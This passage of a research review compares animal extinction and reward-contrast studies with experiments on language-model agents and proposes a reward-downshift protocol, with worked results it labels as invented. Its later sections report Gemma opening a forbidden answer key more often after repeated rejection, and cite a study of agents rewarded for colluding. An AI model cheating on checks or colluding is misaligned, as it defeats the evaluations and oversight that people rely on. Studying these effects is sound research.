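Each failure adds less to *I* as *I* approaches its maximum of 1. With α at 0.1, the first failure in extinction might raise *I* from 0 to 0.1 for a continuously rewarded cue, but only from 0.5 to 0.55 for a partially rewarded one. Pecking at the partially rewarded cue should therefore fall more slowly relative to its starting level.

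To test this, they trained four pigeons with coloured rectangles on a screen. Two colours brought a reward on a quarter of their trials, and a third brought one every time. For one of the partially rewarded colours, the experimenters hid the response key on unrewarded trials. The birds could not make unrewarded pecks at it, so no inhibitory link should have formed. In extinction, pecking at this colour declined about as quickly as pecking at the continuously rewarded one, but pecking at the other partially rewarded colour persisted. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories predict persistence for both partially rewarded colours, since both had often gone unrewarded.

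But the inference account predicts the same result. For the colour with the hidden key, grain had been available every time the key was visible. A bird that noticed this would treat the first unrewarded trials with the key visible as strong evidence of a change. Seitz and colleagues consider a related objection, that the birds perceived the trials without a key as a different situation, but find it less convincing than their own explanation.

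Seitz and colleagues expressed each day's pecking as a share of pecking on the first day of extinction. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the two colours for which pecking later declined quickly had both produced large bursts that day. They acknowledge that the bursts account for much of the difference. Their mathematical model also implies that enough partial reward would eventually stop pecking altogether, which they say experiments do not support.

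Experiments with compound cues suggest that persistence depends on what an animal has learned about particular stimuli. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, first showed that responding extinguished no faster to a cue followed by two food pellets than to a cue followed by one. If the animals were only detecting a drop in the rate of food, they should have noticed the larger drop sooner. A cue rewarded half the time did produce the usual effect of slower extinction.

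They then trained rats with a cue, A, and a compound, AX, that added a second element. When only AX was partially rewarded, responding to AX lasted longer than responding to A. When only A was partially rewarded, responding to both extinguished at similar rates, even though AX had always been rewarded. The rats seem to have applied what they had learned from A's unrewarded trials to AX. A change detector that kept separate records for A and AX would have stopped responding to AX sooner.

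### Missing effects in mice

Two studies from 2025 failed to find the effect in mice. Cazares used shocks instead of rewards. In the first experiment, some mice heard three tones a day, each followed by a shock, while others heard six, half of them followed by a shock. Freezing declined similarly in both groups once the shocks stopped. Cazares then tried more trials, a weaker shock, shocks after only 10 per cent of tones, less training and an added block of tones without shocks. None of these produced the effect. Freezing may be a special case, since an animal hiding from a predator might do better not to adjust its defences to the odds of an attack. The training also took only one or two days, and Cazares notes that studies with more widely spaced sessions have found clearer effects.

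Those explanations do not cover the result in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (Sanderson, Austen and colleagues, 2025), which used sugar pellets. Sanderson and colleagues matched the rate of reward per second of cue, as Chan and Harris had done with rats. Whether pellets had followed every trial or only some made no difference to extinction.

The mice had still learned how reliable the cues were. On trials without a pellet, they checked the food tray more in the moments after a cue that had always brought one than after a cue that had brought one half the time. Checking when food is due is arguably better evidence of an expectancy than continuing to respond for a long time, because it is tied to a particular missing reward.

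### The double runway

Amsel looked for a more immediate sign of frustration than persistence. In 1952 he and Jacqueline Roussel built an apparatus in which one runway led to a box of food and a second runway led from that box to another. They trained hungry rats to run through both, then left the first box empty on a random half of trials. The rats ran faster down the second runway after finding the first box empty. This became known as the frustration effect.

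A strong habit, slow learning or uncertainty about the reward can all make an animal persist in a response that is no longer rewarded. The double runway provides a different test, because the food at the end of the second runway stays the same. A habit of running could keep a rat going at its usual speed, but would not by itself make it run faster after finding the first box empty.

Bower (1962), in *The Influence of Graded Reductions in Reward and Prior Frustrating Events*, measured how the effect varied with the size of the loss. Ten rats got eight pellets in each of the first two boxes for 33 days. On test trials, they ran 26 per cent faster after finding the first box empty. Smaller cuts produced smaller increases, and every rat's average speeds followed the exact order of how much food was missing. Getting 12 or 16 pellets slowed them down. Bower also added a third runway, where the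 effects of shortfalls in the first two boxes combined.

The effect also seems to grow with experience of reward, as it should if the expectancy forms from past outcomes. Stimmel and Adams found a larger increase in speed after 75 rewards in the first box than after 35 (*The magnitude of the frustration effect as a function of the number of previously reinforced trials*).

A simpler explanation is that food slows rats down by making them less hungry. Bower thought this contributed little, because the effect did not shrink over the day's six trials as the rats filled up. Allan Wagner had already run a more direct control in 1959. One group of rats never found food in the first box, and another found it on half of the trials. Wagner compared their speeds in the second runway on trials when the first box was empty, so neither group had just eaten there. The group that sometimes found food ran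 faster.

Staddon (1970), in *Temporal Effects of Reinforcement*, argued that even this control did not rule out another explanation. Animals often pause after a reward because they have learned that the next one will not come soon. When the reward is omitted, they pause less and so respond faster, even if they are not frustrated. Staddon also noted that rats that never find food in the first box run more slowly towards it, which may affect their speed afterwards.

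Staddon also cited an experiment by McHose and Ludvigson that resembles a test for contrast. They trained one group of rats with ten pellets in the first box and another with two, then gave both groups two. Both groups ran down the second runway at the same speed. If the shortfall had frustrated the first group, it should have run faster. This suggests that Bower's graded results may depend more on the amount of food eaten than on the amount expected.

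Results from pigeons provide some support for Staddon. Papini and Hollingsworth found in 1998 that pigeons pecked more after a missed reward than after a reward when the next opportunity came quickly. With longer gaps, the difference disappeared because the birds pecked more after being fed than they had with short gaps, so food had apparently been slowing them down.

In later rat experiments with better controls, researchers attributed part of the extra speed to the surprise of the missing reward, but surprise need not mean frustration. Bower proposed that a rat becomes excited as it approaches expected food, and that if the food is missing, the excitement carries over into the second runway. Hormonal evidence fits frustration better. In 2001 Thomas and Papini found that rats without adrenal glands, which produce the stress hormone corticosterone, did not respond more strongly after a reward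 was omitted.

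## How have language models reacted so far to changed rewards and repeated rejection?

Searches by name in early December 2026 found no full test of successive negative contrast or the partial-reinforcement extinction effect in a language model, though someone may have run one under another name. The closest experiments each lack part of the design, usually a control group with a different reward history.

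Researchers have applied other designs from animal learning to language models. In the yoked design, two animals get identical outcomes but only one can influence them. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies this to copies of one model, and the copies whose rewards depended on their own answers later learned a new task faster. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) adapts the work of Edward Tolman, who showed that rats learn a maze without finding food in it. Models that explored without reward improved somewhat at mathematics, and those that then trained with rewards did slightly better than models that had rewards throughout. Both experiments used training, so the history altered the models' weights as well as their context.

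*Sticky Collusion* (2026) has the design closest to an extinction experiment. It takes saved histories in which agents were rewarded for colluding and continues them with the reward either kept or stopped, sometimes without telling the agents. It also includes pairs of agents that never earned the reward.

### Judging a reward by its neighbour

Contrast depends on comparing a reward with something else, and *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reports one such comparison in language models. Four models played slot machines that came in fixed pairs. In one task, the first pair paid about $15 and $18, the next about $21 and $24, and so on up to $33 and $36. The models played each pair 15 times and saw what both machines paid. They then chose between machines in new pairings, without feedback. A model that had learned the amounts should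 choose the $21 machine over the $18 one, while a model that had learned only which machine beat its partner should choose the $18 one, because it was the better machine in its original pair.

In this task, an ideal player would choose the machine with the better standing in its original pair on 62.5 per cent of the test choices. The models chose it on 72 per cent, and on 93 per cent when the prompt included a comparison of each round's two payments. This bias towards machines with the better standing appeared in two of five tasks with plain records and in four with the comparisons added. Adding the comparisons also raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 per cent but lowered it on the new pairings from 77 to 73 per cent.

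Chat training is not necessary for this effect. Hayes and colleagues ran the dollar task on an early Gemma model trained only to predict text, and it chose the machine with the better standing 91 per cent of the time when the prompt included comparisons. When the prompt gave plain records without comparisons, it chose that machine 61 per cent of the time, about as often as an ideal player would.

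This result doesn't show contrast because the better payment appeared beside the worse one in the same round. A rat in the drinking test has to compare today's solution with the one from the same spout on earlier days. The result still matters for anyone who wants to cut an agent's pay. A payment message such as "4 credits, less than before" would already contain the comparison, so the record should give only the amounts.

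### When the better option changes

More recent experiments change the payoffs over time. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) used a task in which the best choice keeps reversing. They also ran the earlier experiment in which models favoured the option labelled X.

The models played space explorers and chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 gold coins each time. In two of the task's three hidden states, choosing one planet won coins 80 per cent of the time and choosing the other won 20 per cent of the time. In the third, either choice won half of the time. The state changed once a model had chosen the target planet in seven of its last ten trials, or after 16 trials if it had not done so. The states followed a fixed cycle in one version and a random order in the other, and each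 model played each version 200 times. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change and a list of every earlier choice and result.

After a win, all three models chose the same planet again more than 93 per cent of the time. Their reactions to losses differed much more. The table lists the fixed order first and the random order second. The human figures come from earlier data.

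| | Switched after a loss (per cent) | Trials before leaving the old best planet | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 / 3.8 | 19.6 / 27.4 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini-3 | 23.5 / 21.0 | 7.2 / 10.1 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1 / 20.9 | 7.3 / 10.9 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 49.5 | 2.9 | 137 |

Staying after one loss can be sensible, since even the better planet produces a loss a fifth of the time. The odds calculation used earlier for extinction shows when switching becomes reasonable, if we leave out the state in which both planets give rewards equally often. A loss is four times as likely if the planets have swapped, so odds of a swap that start at 1 to 12 rise to 4 to 12 after one loss and 16 to 12 after two in a row. A player who switched after two straight losses would leave the old planet about three trials after a swap, which is roughly what people did. Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2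 took at least seven trials, and DeepSeek-V3.2 took about twenty or more.

Total wins are harder to interpret. Choosing at random would win 125 of the 250 trials on average, so DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse than chance in the fixed order. This is partly because the task moves to the next state early if the player chooses well, but otherwise stays in the current state for the full 16 trials. A player that adapts slowly therefore spends most of the game on the wrong planet.

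All three models persisted longer when the states came in random order. This looks a little like the partial-reinforcement extinction effect, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to unpredictability by committing more firmly to a choice. Part of the difference may come from the measure, which counts how long a model stays with the planet that was best before. In the random order, about a quarter of the changes it covers bring the same planet back as the best one, so staying is correct but still counts as persistence. The average count of 27 trials is also longer than any state can last, so the count must continue past later changes. These problems would explain why the models appeared more rigid in the random order but lost fewer coins. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the expected cost of bad choices after a change fell from 812 coins to 460 in the random order.

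To look for causes, Wang and colleagues fitted the running-average rule from the coding-agent example, with one learning rate for wins and another for losses. In the fixed order, a win moved DeepSeek-V3.2's average 42 per cent of the way towards the new result, but a loss moved it only 3 per cent. Gemini-3 learned equally from both, at about 25 per cent, and still persisted as long as GPT-5.2, which learned less from losses than from wins. According to the fit, Gemini-3 persisted because its choices followed even small differences between the two averages, so similar persistence can have different causes. As with the coding agent, a good fit doesn't show that a model computes a prediction error.

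The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first, so an agent that reasons before it acts might adapt faster. The models may also have simply repeated the most frequent letter in the record, which was a possible explanation for the option labelled X too.

Models may also settle on one option even when the task doesn't encourage it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and models choose which of six potions to try to brew. People gradually explored the range of potions, while most of the models either kept using a single recipe that worked or performed poorly. This is one more reason to compare an agent with copies of itself instead of with people, since a control group of the same model would share this habit.

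None of these experiments varied how well an agent had been doing before a loss. A forum post provides informal evidence from agents that bet real money on whether the price of bitcoin would rise in the next minute. Based on about 12,000 records of the agents' reasoning, it reports that a loss after a mostly winning run changed the reasoning far more than the same loss did early on. That would make sense if the agents had come to expect wins. But the later losses also came after many more rounds, and the post describes no agents that had played equally long with worse results, so it is little more than a reason to run the experiment.

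### Instructions that outlast the payoffs

An agent can also persist because of its instructions. People often keep following a rule they have been given even when it no longer works, and Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, tested four models for the same tendency. On each of 80 rounds, a model chose whether to play rock-paper-scissors against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent, say Sam, was easier to beat, and choosing him won 70 per cent of the time. The experimenters then reversed the odds. In some conditions, the prompt also contained a rule, such as "Sam is not very good at this game".

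When the prompt included the rule, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always stuck with the opponent that the rule favoured. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the change in the odds more closely, though all four models were somewhat insensitive to it. Extended reasoning did little to reduce this insensitivity.

The models may have given more weight to the prompt than to a run of bad luck, which could be reasonable because a statement about Sam's ability is also evidence. Whatever the reason, an expectation of beating Sam that is based on such a statement doesn't meet the first condition for an expectancy, and neither does an expectation based on promised pay. The instructions in a reward-downshift experiment should therefore not mention how much the tasks pay.

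### Does reinforcement learning make agents stubborn?

Persistence might also come from reinforcement learning. Familiar actions usually score well during this training, so it might make agents slower to give them up.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this on small models that they had trained from scratch on nine million text games, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In one of the games, a key opens a normal chest 80 per cent of the time. A few chests have a changed lock, which the key never opens and a hammer always does. Each failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing". If *v* is the share of chests with changed locks, then after *k* failures the chance that this chest is one of them is

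π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

If 5 per cent of locks are changed, the chance that a player's lock has been changed is 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. A player with one attempt left should switch to the hammer once that chance passes about 44 per cent, which happens after the second failure.

The training games came from a scripted player that switched with these probabilities, and the models learned to do nearly the same. Before reinforcement learning, they gave the hammer a probability of 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10 and 77 per cent. It made the models decisive rather than stubborn, since they became more likely to persist after one failure, when persisting was the better choice, and more likely to switch after two, when switching was better.

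The exception came when timely switches were very rare in the training games. When at most one in 232 decisions after two failures was a switch, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and training reduced the slight initial tendency to switch by between a quarter and a half. Reinforcement learning can reward switching only if the model tries it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. Near this boundary, a run usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none.

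These models have at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of about a hundred words, so their numerical results will not apply to a commercial agent. But the experiment shows that a language model can adjust to the number of failures in its context much as the inference account of extinction describes. It also shows how a model could do this without forming an expectancy during the game. The models learned to rely on the key during training, and they first learned to respond well to failure by imitating a player that had done the calculation.

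The same reasoning predicts a partial-reinforcement effect. If the key opened normal chests only half the time, a player should switch after four failures instead of two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the key's reliability at 80 per cent, so they did not test this.

### Frustration under repeated rejection

Other experiments reject a model's answers instead of changing the reward it is offered. Acceptance would count as a reward if an experimenter showed that a model will change its choices or effort to have its answers accepted. A run of rejections would then resemble extinction.

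Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models a task and then rejected every answer for several turns. Some tasks were impossible number puzzles and others were ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each reply from 0 to 10 for explicit negative emotion. On the longest puzzles, the average score for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the share was below 1 per cent.

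Soligo and colleagues then changed what Gemma could read on the impossible puzzles:

| What the context contained | Average frustration |
|---|---|
| Rejections and Gemma's own earlier replies | Rose from 1.5 to 5.5 |
| The same history inside a single user message | Reached 5.7 |
| Rejections, with Gemma's earlier replies hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Neutral replies such as "Continue" | Stayed at about 1.7 |

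Impossible puzzles raised the frustration in Gemma's replies only when the model was also told that its answers were wrong. More than half of the rise disappeared when Gemma's earlier replies were left out of its context, which suggests that the model was partly continuing their tone. The same tendency can make an agent repeat a failed action, so an extinction experiment has to control for it.

Comparing models by how upset they sound can also mislead because training changes how much negative emotion they express. Before chat training, the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families expressed similar amounts. Chat training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to prefer calm replies, using only 280 pairs of examples, and the share of its replies that scored 5 or higher fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Since so little training can nearly eliminate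 frustrated language, a calm reply to a cut in reward is weak evidence that an agent had no expectancy. Choices and effort would be better measures of expectancy.

Jhaveri and colleagues later used more closely matched controls. They tested Gemma 3 27B on twelve scenarios in each of four settings, and paired each scenario with a control conversation that had the same task and number of turns but nothing to provoke frustration. Seven rejections on impossible puzzles raised the average frustration score to 5.8, compared with 3.1 in the control. An opponent that kept dismissing the model and changing its demands raised the score to 3.2, compared with 1.0 in the control. The largest difference came from ordinary requests, where four rejections raised the score to 4.6, compared with 0.3 in the control.

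Rejection had its largest effect on ordinary requests. Ordinary answers usually satisfy people, so Gemma may have learned in training to expect acceptance more on these requests than on an impossible puzzle. But the difference could also arise because the puzzle control was already at 3.1, which left less room for a rise. An expectation learned in training would again fail the first condition, because nothing in the conversation had produced it.

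### Recovery and disagreement between measures

Each conversation ended with an unrelated question about a refrigerator. Gemma's judged frustration fell almost to zero on that turn, but it still reported raised negative feelings on a standard mood questionnaire. The rejections were still in the context, so Gemma may have inferred from them what mood it should report. The quick recovery in tone is equally hard to interpret, because a polite answer about a refrigerator offers little opportunity to complain.

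Which setting was worst also depended on the measure. The judge's frustration ratings exceeded the control by the most on ordinary requests, while self-reported negative feelings rose most with the dismissive opponent. A probe for desperation rose most in a fourth setting, in which a distressed user described a crisis and there was no rejection. A probe for frustration did not change significantly on the puzzles, even though the judge rated those replies as highly frustrated. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that rejection produces a family of related states rather than a single one. It is also possible that some of the measures mostly track the emotional content of the conversation, not how things are going for the model.

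The rise in rule-breaking was uneven too. In 72 new scenarios, Gemma received either seven rejections or seven neutral replies and then got a chance to misbehave. It misbehaved 65 per cent of the time after rejections and 49 per cent after neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. Rejection did not make Gemma worse at an arithmetic task that involved correcting errors. Frustration could explain the increase in cheating, but so could a judgement that an eighth honest attempt was unlikely to work after seven had failed.

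### Different models, identical histories

A model's replies become part of the context for its next turn, so a modified version of Gemma that seems less frustrated after seven rejections may only be responding to its own calmer earlier replies. To control for this, Jhaveri and colleagues generated the conversations with the original Gemma and gave the same text to several modified versions.

All of the modified versions misbehaved less than the original on these identical histories. One had trained on its own correct solutions to maths problems, narrated in a neutral tone, and on examples of finding and fixing mistakes. Its misbehaviour rate was 48 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the original. The rate fell by about 16 points after rejections and about 18 after neutral replies, so most of the improvement was unrelated to rejection.

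Only two modifications reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused. Training the model to have a joyful character reduced it by 12.5 points. Using invented documents that described failure as a normal part of long projects reduced it by 18.7 points. Both modifications also made the model worse at correcting errors.

This comparison keeps the text the same and changes the model, so any difference in behaviour must come from the weights. A test for expectancy needs to give the same model different histories instead. Jhaveri and colleagues varied the history when they compared rejections with neutral replies, but in neither case did Gemma have an earlier run of accepted answers.

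### A tool that never worked

An experiment with a broken tool has the same gap. It also shows why extinction experiments on agents need a control that animal researchers can usually omit. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always returned an error. Without any further message, the model tried the tool an average of about 33 times per task and gave up on 8 per cent of the tasks.

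Unlike an animal that has never earned a reward, Qwen kept trying for 33 attempts without any earlier success, presumably because it had a task to finish and because models learn in training that tools usually work. If another agent tried a tool 33 times after it stopped working, researchers could not tell from that number alone what the agent had learned from its earlier successes. They would need to compare its persistence with that of a copy whose tool had never worked.

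Persistence also depended on what the model read while it was stuck. Santana and Vico sent some copies a friendly first-person message saying that the failure was not their fault and they were free to stop. Those copies gave up on 36 per cent of the tasks and averaged 27 attempts. Neither a technical notice suggesting another approach nor a scrambled version of the friendly message had this effect. The friendly message did not change how often the tool worked. It may simply have given the model permission to stop, so an extinction experiment should keep every message the same apart from the reward.

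### Separating lost success from rejection

Neutral replies control for rejection but not for lost success. To test for lost success, an experimenter could give three copies of a model the same solvable tasks and vary only the user's replies:

| Group | First seven answers | Next four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost success | Accepted | Rejected |
| Rejected throughout | Rejected | Rejected |
| Neutral start | Neutral replies | Rejected |

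The group that is rejected throughout serves as the unshifted control in a contrast experiment. The comparison is a strict test, because frustration in Gemma builds up with each rejection and this group receives seven more rejections than the lost-success group. If the lost-success group still showed more frustration or less effort over the last four answers, accumulated rejection could not explain the difference.

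If the lost-success group showed less frustration than the group with more rejections, the result would be ambiguous, since fewer rejections could cancel out the effect of an expectancy. The neutral-start group is a better comparison because it receives the same number of rejections as the lost-success group. If seven accepted answers lead a model to expect acceptance, it should react more strongly to rejection than a model that has had no earlier verdicts. If the model mainly continues in its earlier tone, it should react less strongly, because the seven successes would leave a more cheerful record to continue.

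Jhaveri and colleagues recommend giving models a history of success or failure before a safety evaluation, because a fresh copy shows how a model behaves in only one state. An evaluation that followed their advice and included all three groups could also test whether losing success changes a model's behavior.

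## How would a reward-downshift experiment be run on an agent?

An agent version of the rats' drinking test would compare copies of one model that differ only in the rewards they have earned. The protocol below is a proposal, and its worked examples use invented results. The experiment first needs a reward that makes a difference to the agent, which is harder to find than it sounds.

### Do credits make an agent work?

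Promised rewards seem to affect what language models choose more than how hard they work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities, and inferred each model's ranking from its choices. The rankings predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose prize was an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Other language models, which were not told which outcome was at stake, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

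The models could have done better work. When the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

Offers of money did no better. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models money for each correct answer on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and accuracy did not change. But accuracy is a poor measure of effort on some of these tasks. For example, every model added three numbers correctly every time. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that promising $1,000 made older models more likely to choose a task but had mixed effects on their effort once they started. Telling them that a task was futile lowered their effort more consistently, which is mildly encouraging for a contrast experiment because it looks for a fall in effort.

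The rewards in these studies were only promised. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) credited coins to three Claude models as they explored four rooms of letters. When the room of hostile letters paid 20 coins per visit and the room about the model's favourite topics paid 2, all three models read more hostile letters than they had without payment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 2.4 to 5.8. But some models entered and left the best-paid room without reading anything, and when rooms charged for entry, Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that not telling the models what the coins were for may have contributed to this behaviour.

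An agent that chooses 32 credits over 4 may still not work harder for them, so the preliminary check should use the same measure as the main experiment. If copies that earn 32 credits per task put in no more effort than copies that earn 4, a later failure to find contrast in effort would be uninformative. The experimenter could then measure choices instead, if the larger reward affects those.

### Giving the agent something to cut back on

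The experiment needs a task on which the agent can do more or less work, in place of the running or eating measured in animals. For example, the agent could look for a mistake in a short set of invoices and run up to twelve optional extra checks before it submits an answer. Each check costs 0.02 credits, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The experimenter instructs the agent to earn as many credits as it can but doesn't mention how much a task pays. The agent learns that from the payment message after each task.

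The small penalty for checking gives the agent a reason to stop. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* describes a similar penalty on one possible answer, used to represent the effort an animal makes when it presses a panel.

The charge also makes it possible to work out what a purely calculating agent would do. Suppose the agent thinks that its first answer has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong and that each check halves the remaining chance. The *n*th check is then worth

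pay × 0.5ⁿ⁺¹

For a 4-credit task, the sixth check is worth about 0.031 credits. The seventh is worth about 0.016, less than the check costs, so the agent should stop at six. For a 32-credit task, it should stop at nine, because each time the pay halves, the best number of checks falls by one. An agent that responded only to current pay would drop from nine checks to six as soon as it knew about the cut, and would then run as many checks as a copy that had always earned 4 credits.

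Six checks out of a possible twelve leaves room for effort to rise or fall. Daniel warns that if control animals hardly drink the weaker solution, shifted animals can't drink measurably less. The workload may need adjusting too. In *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure*, Mármol Contreras, Vasquez and colleagues (2023) found that rats that needed 20 presses per reward earned too few rewards, so they had to repeat the downshift experiment with a requirement of 12.

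The invoices should be easy enough that the agent nearly always answers correctly. Otherwise an agent that cut back on checks would start losing payments, and the lost payments could reduce its effort further.

Savings also complicate the comparison. After twelve tasks, one agent has earned 384 credits and the other 48, before charges, so the richer one may put less effort into earning the next 4. The software can hide the running total and set a separate earnings goal for each task, though an agent could still add up the payments itself.

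Optional checks are only one possible measure:

| Measure | Sign of contrast after the cut | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Optional checks | Fewer checks than the control group | The agent may repeat its earlier number of checks |
| Paid tool calls, such as buying a second opinion | Fewer purchases | Earlier high pay may leave more to spend |
| Quitting | The agent ends the session sooner | Each run gives only one result |
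| An alternative task that always pays 3 credits | The agent switches to it more often | Choices may depend on the names or order of the options |

Switching to the alternative would be a striking result, because the main task still pays 4 credits and the agent loses one credit with each switch. If the agent hoped that the 32-credit reward would return, it would have even more reason to stay with the main task.

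Quitting seems to be a usable measure. Santana and Vico read the last messages from all 43 tasks their model abandoned and found every one coherent, which suggests that the model ended the tasks deliberately instead of breaking down.

The experiment should record what the agent writes about its rewards, but not as the main measure. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad various wins and losses would feel, and found that the ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts of money did. Jhaveri and colleagues found that the frustration a judge saw in a reply did not predict whether the model would misbehave. The length of the agent's answers is not a much better measure. Nahum and colleagues found that longer answers went with higher reported motivation, but the correlations were only about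 0.2 to 0.3.

### Four groups and twenty tasks

Each run starts with an empty context, and the experimenter assigns it at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Tasks 1–12 | Tasks 13–20 |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | 32 credits | 4 credits |
| Low to low | 4 credits | 4 credits |
| High to high | 32 credits | 32 credits |
| Low to high | 4 credits | 32 credits |

*Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions* describes the same arrangement in mice, which were switched between 32 and 4 per cent sucrose and compared with unshifted controls.

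The low-to-low group, whose reward stays low throughout, is the control for the group whose reward is cut. The high-to-high group shows whether effort drifts over twenty tasks when the reward stays the same, which could happen because the context gets longer.

The agent does its work on task 13 before it sees the smaller payment, so contrast can begin only on task 14, which leaves seven tasks on which to observe it. During task 13, the high-to-low and high-to-high agents still have identical reward histories, so they should make the same number of checks. If they differ by more than chance allows, the high-to-low agent has learned of the cut from something other than the payment.

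### The contrast score

The score for each task after the shift is

C = mean effort of the low-to-low group − mean effort of the high-to-low group

A positive score means contrast. In the invented results below, the low-to-low group makes 6.0 checks on every task. One set of shifted agents shows contrast and the other shows reversed contrast.

| Task | Checks, contrast | C | Checks, reversed contrast | C |
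|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9.0 | −3.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| 14 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 8.6 | −2.6 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 8.3 | −2.3 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| 17 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 7.7 | −1.7 |
| 18 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 7.4 | −1.4 |
| 19 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

In the contrast columns, C starts at 1.9 and falls to 0.2 as the agents recover. The reversed-contrast columns come from the running average described earlier. The agent makes one fewer check each time the average halves, so the number of checks falls toward six but never below it.

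Reversed contrast would not show that the agent lacked an expectancy. An agent that confidently expected 32 credits to return would make more checks, because it would have more to lose from a wrong answer. Contrast would occur only if the shortfall also reduced effort in some other way. The agent couldn't be saving effort for better times, as in the foraging model, because it can't postpone a task or carry unused effort forward.

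Daniel describes a common statistical mistake that would make the two patterns hard to tell apart. Researchers sometimes test whether the shifted and unshifted groups changed by different amounts between the two phases, and treat a significant difference as contrast. Both sets of agents in the table would show such a difference, so researchers have to compare the groups on the tasks after the shift.

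The experimenter should also decide beforehand which of those tasks to average, because choosing them after seeing the results would make it easy to find a positive stretch by luck. Over tasks 14 to 17, the mean score is 1.4 for contrast and about −2.2 for reversed contrast.

An agent whose context shows nine checks on each of twelve tasks may keep making nine by copying its earlier behavior, which could hide a real effect of the downshift. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), recording a failed tool call in the context made all six tested models more likely to write the same call again. In one version of the experiment, the software should therefore delete the record of checks after each task and leave only the task, the answer and the payment.

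### Large numbers without large rewards

A positive C would mean that earning 32 credits lowered the agent's later effort. It would not yet show that the agent had expected another 32, because the number itself might affect its effort.

Language models show anchoring, in which a number seen just beforehand shifts a later judgement, even when the number is irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a decision model called Jev changed its average sentence for a shoplifter when the prompt mentioned the total of two dice. More reasoning may not remove the effect. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), longer deliberation had no effect on anchoring, and an instruction to restate every number in the prompt produced a slight reduction that fell just short of statistical significance. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models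 are more susceptible when they have low confidence in their answer. An agent deciding how many checks to run is likely to have low confidence, because no number is obviously correct.

Anchoring usually pulls a judgement towards a number seen earlier, so a record full of 32s might lead to more checks and hide contrast. The greater danger is that 4 looks small compared with 32.

Marks and Vollberg's ratings show how large a yardstick effect could be. They fitted curves in which the rated feeling grows as a power of the amount of money. For the two models they tested most fully, the exponent was about 0.16 to 0.20 when each amount appeared alone, 0.34 to 0.56 when the model could see its earlier ratings, and 0.87 to 0.98 when all the amounts appeared together. On those curves, a gain one-eighth the size of another would be rated about 70 per cent as good in the first case, 30 to 50 per cent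 in the second, and about 15 per cent in the third. An agent that has only ever seen payments of 4 may therefore value them more than an agent that can also see twelve earlier payments of 32, even if neither has predicted its next payment. These were ratings of feelings, not measurements of effort, but the experiment needs a control for this possibility.

One control gives extra low-to-low agents an irrelevant number with each payment, such as the output of a random-number generator. The number is 32 for the first twelve tasks and 4 afterwards, while the pay stays at 4 credits. A comparison group sees the number 4 every time. Reward expectancy predicts no difference between the groups, because neither has earned 32 credits. If the first group made 5.6 checks and the second made 6.0, the number alone would account for 0.4 of the 1.9-check difference in the worked example, leaving 1.5.

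An index from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) can show the direction of the effect:

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

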